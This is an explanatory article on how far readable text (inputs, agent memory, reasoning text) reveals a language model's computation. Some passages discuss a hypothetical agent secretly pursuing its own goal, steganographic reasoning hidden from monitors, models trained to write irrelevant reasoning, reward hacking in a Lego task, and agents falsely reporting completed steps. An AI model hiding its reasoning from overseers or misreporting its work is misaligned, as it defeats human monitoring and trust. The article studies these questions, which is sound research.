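# Interpretability of language models whose inputs and states are readable text

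## How a language model turns readable text into an output

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chat assistants and coding tools work by repeating this operation many times. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes answering a question and following an instruction as predicting text, just as the model did in training.

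Interpretability research tries to find out how a language model arrives at its output. Language models compute with long lists of numbers, which nobody can read the way they read prose. The models can still look easy to interpret because their input is prose, and many systems built on them also keep their memory, plans and intermediate working in prose. How much can a person learn from this text about why the model produced its output, and how much is only in the numbers?

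### One input, step by step

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles to study how models follow changes. A simplified version of these puzzles is "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Move the apple to Box 1. Box 1 contains the". After the move, Box 1 holds both fruits, so a correct continuation names one and then the other.

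A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with the preceding space attached, but rarer words are split into several tokens. If every word, digit and punctuation mark counts as one token, the example has 25. Each token has an index number in a fixed vocabulary. A person can still read the input at this stage, because a lookup table converts the numbers back into text.

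Next, the model uses each index number to look up one row of a large table, the embedding matrix, and replaces the token with that row of numbers, called the token's embedding. An embedding had 512 numbers in the original transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models build, and can have tens of thousands in large models. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the digit "1" starts from identical embeddings in all three places it appears in the example: the peach's location, the destination of the move and the final question. The model also needs the order of the tokens, so in the simplest design it adds a second vector to each embedding to represent the token's position.

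From here on, each of the 25 positions has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts one layer's work into one line:

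$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two added terms come from the layer's two components.

Attention is the only component that moves information from one position to another. The example needs it badly: the last token is "the", and the embedding of "the" holds nothing about fruit or boxes. A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, set out what each head does. It multiplies the vector at the current position $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$, and the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by two further matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Then it compares the query with each key and takes a weighted sum of the values:

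$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. As an invented example with only three positions, suppose a head at the final "the" scores "peach" at 2, the second "apple" at 1 and "Box" at 0. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After one more matrix multiplication, the head adds the resulting vector, which draws mostly on the position of "peach", to the stream at "the".

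The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. What the model computes at the word "peach" cannot depend on the move, which comes later in the text, and nothing it computes before the last sentence can depend on which box the question is about.

The feedforward network, the layer's other component, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number (called a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Some models stack a dozen of these layers, and others stack 96 or more. In the early layers, the stream at the last position mostly represents the word "the". Jurafsky and Martin note that near the top layer it usually represents the next token.

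At the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the scores into a list of probabilities that a person can read, with perhaps 0.55 for "peach", 0.30 for "apple", and tiny amounts for tens of thousands of other tokens. A sampling rule then picks one token. It may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called the temperature to control how often a less probable token is chosen. The system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the resulting 26 tokens. This repeats until the model produces a special end-of-response token, and only the text carries over from one run to the next. Because random drawing can yield "peach" one time and "apple" the next from the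 same input, an account of the model's computation can explain at most why "peach" had a probability of 0.55, not why it was drawn.

So a person can read both the input and the output. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can also print every number in between, but those numbers are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of residual-stream vectors, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but different numbers throughout. The 300th number in the vector therefore has no meaning of its own. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A feedforward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues count 100 upstream neurons for every dimension.

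Because the design is additive, an analyst can see which head raised the score for "peach" and by how much. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show that, normalisation aside, the score is a sum of one term for each attention head, one for each feedforward network and one for the original embedding. It is harder to explain why a head raised the score, because its inputs are vectors that earlier layers produced.

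### The input, the agent's notes and the reasoning text

The prose around a model comes in three kinds, and people tend to take each of them for an explanation, for somewhat different reasons.

One readable text is the input, which is often longer than the user thinks because most chat products add a hidden system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before whatever the user types. Input text looks like an explanation because the reader can solve the problem from it. Someone who sees the model answer "peach" can find "the peach is in Box 1" in the input and then has their own reason for the answer. The model had the same sentence available, but that doesn't establish what the model did with it.

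Another kind is the memory or plan that an agent keeps. An agent is a language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine or a calendar. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of ReAct, a 2023 design by Yao and colleagues in which the model alternates between a written thought, an action and an observation from outside. In their example, the agent has to find out which device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was designed for. It writes that it should look up the Apple Remote, searches for it and gets back a page that names a program, Front Row. After a search for "Front Row" fails, the agent writes that it should try "Front Row (software)", runs that search and answers "keyboard function keys". The model receives the whole history as input at every turn. In the boxes example, such an agent might keep the note "Box 0: empty. Box 1: peach,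 apple". An agent's text resembles a logbook in giving a reason before each action, and readers of logbooks usually assume that the stated reason was the real one.

The last kind of text is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, also known as chain of thought. Developers first got it by putting worked examples in the prompt, and they now train models to produce it by default. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to reach 30 cm. This kind of text most resembles an explanation, because the steps are in the right order, use words like "therefore", and lead a reader who checks them to the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025),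 in *State over Tokens*, think the name "chain of thought" adds to this impression by suggesting that the steps are the thoughts. They separate the reasoning tokens, which the model uses as input for its next step, from the reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading those tokens as English. They also note that developers optimise the final answer for people to read as a solution, while some training methods reward only the answer and put no constraint on the tokens before it, as long as they help.

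The model processes all three kinds of text as tokens, which it converts to vectors. It generated an agent's notes and reasoning text in earlier passes, so we can ask how it produced them, just as we can for the final answer.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Barez and colleagues define an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced a particular output. By that definition, the note "Box 1: peach, apple" is an explanation only when somebody offers it as the reason the model answered "peach".

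Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to write convincing ones for another system's decisions, though nothing ties these to how that system made the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two properties, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all when it has legal consequences. An explanation can also be faithful but unhelpful. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, observe that a printout of the model's weights is perfectly faithful by definition, but hardly anyone could learn anything from it.

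A useful explanation has to leave some things out. Barez and colleagues require it to be a correct causal abstraction of the computation, which means it must name the factors that mattered and accurately describe how they led to the output, but may omit the rest. They break this requirement into four conditions for reasoning text. Each example below shows a failure.

| Condition | Requirement | Example of a failure |
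|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each written step makes a difference to the answer | Someone changes "the peach stays in Box 1" to "the peach leaves Box 1", and the model still answers "peach" |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the written reasoning | The prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint |
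| Completeness | The text includes every factor that was critical | The text cites the move, but the model favours whichever object the prompt names most often |
| Soundness | The steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic | "The apple moves to Box 1, so the peach must leave it" |

The conditions overlap. The copied hint, for example, fails both completeness and dependence. Barez and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about soundness. They say it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but later call all four conditions jointly necessary. The first position seems better. If a model really did drop the peach from Box 1 because the apple arrived, the last line of the table would faithfully report a bad inference, and correcting it would make it less faithful. Soundness matters for whether people should rely on the reasoning, which is separate from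 whether the text describes it.

Researchers can't check faithfulness by inspection, because they would have to compare an account with the middle of the network, which is unreadable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, concludes that they have to use proxies, that each proxy rests on its own assumptions, and that different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness. It also helps to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do, because an account can get the main factor right and miss a smaller one.

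### Predicting the answer to a changed input

If an explanation describes how a model reached its answer, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model will do when the input changes. Chen and colleagues call this proxy counterfactual simulatability, and measuring it requires no access to the network's internals. In their example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will infer that the model also answers "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" and can check by asking it.

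An explanation can be scored on precision and generality. Precision is the share of changed inputs on which the reader's inference matches the model's output, counting only inputs where the explanation supports an inference. If it supports one for eight changed inputs and six of those inferences match, its precision is 0.75. Generality measures how varied those inputs are, calculated as one minus their average pairwise similarity, so an explanation that covers only eight near-copies of the original question scores low.

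Deciding what an explanation supports takes some judgement. Suppose a model says that a monkey would not outlive a human and cites the two lifespans. Some annotators thought this settled what the model would say about turtles and sharks, because the same method applies. Others disagreed, because the text gives no lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore ask whether the explanation logically entails an answer, and let people fill gaps with common knowledge. However, the model may lack that knowledge. For a person who knows that pigs are omnivores, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can. A model that doesn't know pigs are omnivores might answer "no" and still be consistent with its explanation, but the explanation would score lower on the test.

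A further difficulty with a puzzle like the boxes is that the reader can solve it, so anyone who expects the model to be right will predict most of its answers without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by running the test in two phases. A predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and guesses the new answer. The predictor then guesses again with the explanation added, and only the improvement counts in the explanation's favour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two-phase design with human users and with language models as judges, and treats the result as a measure of how useful an explanation is.

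The choice of changed input matters just as much. Suppose the model in the running example answers "apple" and writes that the apple has moved to Box 1, but it actually picks the object that the prompt names most often, which is also the apple. Replacing "apple" with "pear" throughout will not expose this, since the written reason and the actual rule both predict "pear". Changing the instruction to "Move the apple to Box 2" will expose it, because a reader who trusts the written reason now expects "peach", but the model still answers "apple".

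Correct predictions support an explanation only for the kinds of input that someone has tested, and two very different computations can give the same output on all of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on tools that describe activations in words, therefore calls for a check that could refute the explanation, which is to predict how the model behaves when someone intervenes on it. In the boxes example, one such prediction would be that replacing a specified activation at the final "the" changes the output from "peach" to "apple".

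## Arguments about what a text state can and cannot reveal

When an agent keeps its goals and plans in a text file, people can read them. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make the most optimistic case for such records in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They argue that these agents act as if they have beliefs and desires, so we can explain and predict their behaviour much as we do a person's.

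### Goals and plans stored as sentences

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 around the model GPT-3.5. Each resident is an agent with a text backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. A program records what the agent observes as sentences in a file called the memory stream. The file soon becomes long, so the model scores each memory for importance and picks out the relevant ones. The model also adds generalisations from these memories to the file, and each day it drafts a plan that it can revise as things happen. One agent, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the other residents for their votes. Anyone who had read Sam's file that morning could have predicted most of this.

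The program around the model passes it some sentences as goals and others as observations, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this is what makes a sentence work as a goal. They accept that nobody can read the network that turns goals into plans, but point out that nobody can read a person's neurons either, and we still explain a trip to the shop by saying that the person wanted milk. They call the readable beliefs, desires and plans "personal" processes, and the workings of the network "subpersonal". They also expect the model's stated reasons to hold up when circumstances change. If GPT-4 lists the pros and cons of a plan, for example, the list should match how it would change the plan in other situations. Counterfactual simulatability measures this kind of match, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report no test of it.

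Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether a future model could organise a Valentine's Day party while secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Its weights do not change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where they think the scheme would not be secret. They add that the model has no information that its outputs steer an agent. That is doubtful for a design like ReAct, where every input contains the history of the agent's actions. Their argument about memory is stronger, but it assumes that someone reading the memory would recognise the scheme.

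When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted an earlier version on a research forum, a commenter asked how much of anyone's real beliefs and desires text can capture. One of their own examples shows why this matters. Researchers trained a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent can simply be given the instruction in English, because the model has enough common sense to rule out flipping. But that common sense is in the weights, and the file contains only the instruction. A reader who uses the file to predict the agent's behaviour has to assume that the model will interpret the instruction as a person would.

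A critic raised a harder case in an online discussion of the argument. BabyAGI, an early language agent, keeps a list of tasks. Suppose a programmer adds a function that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it on retrieval. The file then contains "Do not write a poem about existential risk", but the agent writes the poem. The two philosophers replied that stored sentences need not have their ordinary meanings. They argued that an agent's architecture determines how it uses the text, so a person who knows the architecture can translate it. Here, someone can read the added function and interpret the file correctly.

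That answers the critic's example, in which ordinary code does the reversing, but the model itself might use the text in an unusual way.

### The text as a state

Levy and colleagues start from what the tokens do for the model. Let $S_0$ be the user's input and let $M$ be one run of the model, which takes a sequence of tokens and returns a single token. Then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the new token to the end. $M$ is the same function every time, if we count the random seed used for sampling as part of its input. In the boxes example, $S_0$ is the puzzle and $S_1$ is the puzzle with "peach" added, which is all that the first run passes on.

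In practice, systems store more than the text. They save time by keeping the keys and values from earlier positions in a key-value cache. Levy and colleagues reply that the cache contains only what the model would otherwise recompute from the tokens. The vectors at each position don't depend on later tokens, so adding a token at the end leaves them unchanged, and the stored vectors are the same as the recomputed ones.

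The cache adds nothing for a model that can recompute it, but a person can't recompute it by reading. At the word "peach" in the puzzle, some layer may compute a fact that isn't in the text, and later positions can use it.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. The person would write down whatever they need for the next interval. They might do several calculations in their head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else. Someone watching the board would see every word but still miss most of the work. Levy and colleagues therefore distinguish a state, which holds what is needed for the next step, from a log, which records what happened. Quite different computations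 can leave the same state behind.

### The Catalan numbers, written in two ways

Their main example replaces the language model with a simple program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. It begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number comes from the ones before it:

$$C_0 = 1, \qquad C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

On each run, the program reads the numbers written so far, applies the formula and adds the result to the end. If someone asks for the sixth number, it first writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. On its last run it computes

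$$(1 \times 14) + (1 \times 5) + (2 \times 2) + (5 \times 1) + (14 \times 1) = 42.$$

All five written numbers contribute to the answer, but the text contains none of these products and doesn't mention the formula.

A reader can't work out the method from the sequence, because other methods produce the same one. For example, the Catalan numbers also follow the rule

$$C_n = \frac{2(2n-1)}{n+1}\, C_{n-1},$$

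which needs only the latest number and gives $3 \times 14 = 42$. Programs using the two formulas write identical text, but they react differently to a change in it. If someone replaces the 2 with a 3 before the last run, the program that uses the sum answers 47, while the one that uses only the latest number still answers 42.

The text can also omit results. Levy and colleagues describe a program that computes two numbers per run and writes only the second, which would leave 1, 5 and 42. (They give the written values as 1, 2 and 5, apparently by mistake.)

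In the other version of the example, the program writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. On each run it subtracts 10 from every number it reads, applies the sum formula, and adds 10 to the result before writing it down. At the end it subtracts 10 from 52 and reports 42. The program can use these numbers just as well as the plain ones. A reader who took them at face value would see that they don't fit the formula, and might wrongly conclude that the program had made mistakes or had ignored its own text and found 42 some other way. Levy and colleagues think the same could happen with words, so that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the phrase might encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

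### Recovering the translation

The philosophers' reply still works for the shifted program, because the code contains an instruction to subtract 10 and anyone who reads the code can translate the numbers.

With a language model, the subtraction would be somewhere in the weights. The program around the model shows which text goes into which prompt, but not how the model uses that text. One could argue that the translation is recoverable in principle, since the weights determine it. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present language agents as a way to get explainable behaviour without first having to understand the network, and that advantage is lost if the translation is in the network.

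People might also work out a code from behaviour. Anyone who saw 52 lead to the answer 42, and 24 lead to 14, would soon guess the rule. A code that changed with the context would be much harder to work out, and undetectable steganography would be harder still. Steganography hides information in text that looks innocent, so a translation can exist even if no outsider can find it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, note that transformers can in theory support the undetectable kind. They expect that training a model to do this would eventually succeed.

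A translation would also solve only part of the problem. The plain Catalan sequence needs no translation but still doesn't show which formula the program used. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can accept this because they count the method as subpersonal. Their remaining claim is that an agent's stored goals and plans, correctly translated, predict what it will do. That may well be true of many agents, but researchers have to check it for each design. This is easiest under strict mediation, where later steps can use the past only through the text state.

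### What a model can compute without writing anything down

A better reason to expect useful information in the text is that one run of the model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. Within a run, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A result that first appears in layer 40 is available only from layer 41 upwards, even with the cache. The model can get the result back to the first layer only by writing it as a token.

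Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially with input length. These circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

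*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that a transformer that answers without first writing reasoning text can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming its arithmetic precision grows logarithmically with input length. The paper attributes this limit to the high degree of parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at large scale. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to much higher precision than anyone could use in practice. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without reasoning text inside TC⁰.

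This allows a lot of unwritten work. Adding a long list of numbers, multiplying and dividing are all in TC⁰. A boxes puzzle with one move doesn't require written steps.

Some problems probably require a model to write down intermediate steps if it is to solve them at every length. For example, a model might be told which of five boxes holds each of five fruits, given a long list of instructions such as "swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 4", and asked whether every fruit ends up where it started. A network with enough layers can answer for lists up to some length, but most theorists believe that no fixed depth is enough for lists of every length. This follows if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the model writes down the new arrangement after every swap, each step is easy.

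### Theorems about intermediate tokens

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. Their construction uses one token per gate. At each position, the positional encoding specifies the type of the next gate and where to find its inputs. An attention layer fetches those inputs, the feedforward network computes the gate, and the model writes the result as 0 or 1, which the next run can use from its first layer. For example, if the circuit computes "(NOT A) AND B", where A is 0 and B is 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate.

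A person reading "1 1" would learn almost nothing about the method, because the circuit's layout is in the positional encodings. The computation needs the text, but the text explains it no better than the plain Catalan sequence explains its formula. The text does have to contain results, and Li and colleagues use this requirement to explain why, in a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

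Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, looked at how the number of intermediate tokens matters. Write $n$ for the length of the input, $t(n)$ for the number of intermediate tokens, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the set of problems that transformers can then solve. They proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

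The left side means that a transformer can imitate one step of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, with each token it writes. The right side means that the transformer can do no more than a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to $t(n) + \log n$. A separate upper bound shows that a Turing machine can do what the transformer does in roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps. Together with the earlier results, these bounds imply the following.

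| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Multiplying long numbers |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most, problems that need memory proportional to $\log n$ | Merrill and Sabharwal know of no problem for which so few tokens help |
| Proportional to $n$ | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading | Following swaps among five boxes |
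| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Solving linear equalities |

These results depend on several assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs of what extra tokens make possible use idealised attention, which averages equally over the positions it selects and cannot look at the current position, and a slightly more general normalisation than usual. Their upper limits hold without these changes. Li and colleagues assume that numbers are stored with a fixed number of digits, which is closer to real hardware, but allow different weights for each input length. With that precision, a transformer that answers directly cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Most of the other gaps between what transformers can do with and without written steps rest on unproved, though widely believed, conjectures.

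The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four artificial tasks, including shuffles of five objects. Some models learned to give the answer directly, while others learned to write out the partial results first and were scored as correct only if every partial result was right. A third group had the partial results as extra training targets but never received them back as input, to test whether the extra information alone would explain any improvement. On the shuffling task, only the models that wrote partial results and reused them did well. Accuracy without written steps was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing. On repeated squaring, a single layer was enough once the model wrote out its steps.

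### How much sequential work fits into one run

The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't give a figure for any real model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a measure that does, called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of basic operations between one readable point and the next. They calculate that it is at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

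At the research organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate the depth as

$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17).$$

A hypothetical model with 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of $60 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 4{,}920$. Doubling the length of the text would add only 60. Among open models that write reasoning text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and depths have grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly lengthened models' computations by having them write more. But it is hard to say how much reasoning fits into several thousand operations, since most of these are steps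 in matrix multiplications.

Some newer designs do more computation between tokens. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes each token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. The recursion of Levy and colleagues still describes such a model, but each $M$ involves more computation. With a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input, possibly many times, without producing a readable token. The more of these steps it takes, the longer its reasoning can be.

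This became a public issue with GPT-6 Astra, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would cause the model to reveal less of its thinking. In September 2026, Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* covered the reaction to reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Astra's reasoning text is also substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible but unestablished cause.

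These figures depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, generates text by revising many tokens together over a series of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives it 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret what passes from one step to the next, but only 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues count ordinary tokens as readable even when later training has garbled the text, because they want a measure that developers can calculate before training. A low depth on their scale therefore means that a long computation has to go through tokens, though a person may not be able to follow them.

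### Whether models use private codes

The shifted Catalan program shows that a private code is possible, but it is not evidence that any language model has one. The program's extra subtractions and additions also have no benefit.

Another reason to expect ordinary meanings is that models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and treating "14" or "therefore" as people do helps them predict it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the main reason people can understand reasoning text. Levy and colleagues similarly hypothesize that an elaborate code might go against what the model learned from human writing or require additional computation.

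Later training could weaken this effect, especially when it rewards only correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it has so far shaped reasoning text less than the initial training did, but warn that this may change if developers do much more of it. They cite tests in which models needed written reasoning to solve a task and had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn to separate its text from its answer when trained to, even if it is otherwise bad at this.

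Levy and colleagues overstate their case when they say that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. Their account shows that tokens can help a model continue without being a faithful explanation, and experiments have found unfaithful examples, but neither shows that the tokens are always unfaithful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that models often imitate the way people write out their reasoning, and that the text can then serve as an explanation. Levy and colleagues do identify a possible conflict. The tokens that best help the model continue may be hard for people to follow, and a clear narrative may leave out something the model needs. The conflict hardly arises in a small boxes puzzle, where "Box 1: peach, apple" is useful to both the model and a human reader.

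Omissions are a more immediate problem than coded meanings. A model performs thousands of operations in sequence to write each token, so the text leaves out most of the computation even when every word has its usual meaning. A reader who sees 14 in the middle of a calculation can reasonably assume that it means fourteen, but has much less reason to assume that the surrounding text shows how the model got there.

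## Experiments with systems built around a text state

Well before large language models were common, some reinforcement learning researchers gave agents text descriptions instead of images. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Language is Power* (Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2019) used ViZDoom, a 3D shooting game. A program divided each frame into patches, counted the objects in each patch and wrote the counts as sentences, using one of ten wordings picked at random for each patch. A neural network then took the sentences as input and chose the next action.

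The agents that read text mostly earned more reward than agents that saw the screen or a map with every object labelled. Schwartz and colleagues also wrote that their descriptions helped to interpret an agent's state, but they measured only reward, and nobody in the study used the descriptions to predict or explain a move. The descriptions are about the game, not the network, so they would be just as readable if the network were untrained and acted at random.

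Reinforcement learning normally rates each situation with a number, the reward the agent can expect from there. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces that number with a paragraph of text. GPT-4 writes the paragraphs, then reads them to choose a move. In Frozen Lake, a small grid of slippery ice with holes, four rounds of this raised the average value of the agent's position from 0.062 to 0.327, compared with 0.555 for the best possible policy.

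Feng and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits, but they support this only with examples and acknowledge that they judged the texts purely by how well the agent performed. One of their examples shows why performance isn't enough to judge interpretability. In the paragraph for one square, moving down risks an immediate fall into a hole, yet it is also the first step of the safest path, which supposedly avoids immediate risks. A reader could not tell from this which move to expect, but could see that something is wrong, which would not be visible in a single number. They also found that GPT-4 sometimes wrote false statements, which accumulated because each paragraph drew on earlier ones.

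### The same facts in a different format

When people explain an agent's action by citing its state, they usually mean the facts in that state. For example, they might say that the agent moved a disk because the disk was on top of Peg A. If only the facts matter, the agent should do about as well when it gets them in another format.

In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. They kept each model fixed and changed only how the prompt presented the position. The sentence version listed the disks on Peg A and described the other pegs as empty. The dictionary version was `{"A":[2,1,0], "B":[], "C":[]}`, and the matrix version was `[[2,1,0], [-1,-1,-1], [-1,-1,-1]]`, where −1 marks an empty space. A score of 1 means the model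 solved the puzzle.

| Model | Sentence | Matrix | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Phi4-14B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Some models treated −1 as a disk. Given the dictionary, LLaVA-7B kept trying to take disks from empty pegs. Models that succeeded used the empty brackets to rule out illegal moves. Llama's drop is statistically significant, but DeepSeek's gain is not. The scores are also rather unstable. DeepSeek scored 0.70 with a summary of its past moves in one experiment and 0.49 in another that seems to have used the same setting. All of these models are well behind today's best, which may be less sensitive to format.

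*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) reports large effects in a traffic game. Eighteen copies of GPT-4o each chose a route in each of 40 rounds. On both ordinary routes, a driver lost 10 points for every driver on one stretch and a fixed 210 points on the other. A free link let drivers combine the two variable stretches and avoid the fixed ones. A driver loses at most 180 points on a variable stretch, with all 18 drivers on it, so a driver is never worse off taking the link, and game theory predicts that everyone will. In an earlier experiment with people, an average of 14.82 out of 18 took the link.

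On average, 4.74 agents took the link when they received a full transcript of earlier rounds, and 10.88 did when they received a summary of each round's choices and payoffs. This comparison mixes two changes, because the transcript also contained the agent's own earlier replies. Goodyear and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by replacing the payoff in the summary with the agent's regret, which is how much higher its payoff would have been on the best route. The average rose from 10.88 to 17.36, even though the agents already knew the cost rules and how many drivers had taken each route, and so could have calculated the regret themselves.

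An explanation that attributes a driver's choice to the payoffs in its summary may be true, but it leaves out that the driver would probably have chosen differently if the summary had given regrets instead. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, the explanation is incomplete. The format is as visible as the facts, but readers can't tell from the prompt which features of the format matter, and ordinary prompts have the same problem. These results are averages over whole games, so they don't show that any particular choice would have changed or that the models ignored the facts.

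In some cases the state does seem to explain what went wrong. Wong and colleagues also tested agents in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as picking up an object. Weaker models sometimes wrote in their summaries that they had picked up the object when they hadn't, and then stopped as if the task was complete. To confirm that the false summary caused the agent to stop, someone would have to correct the summary and check whether the agent carried on.

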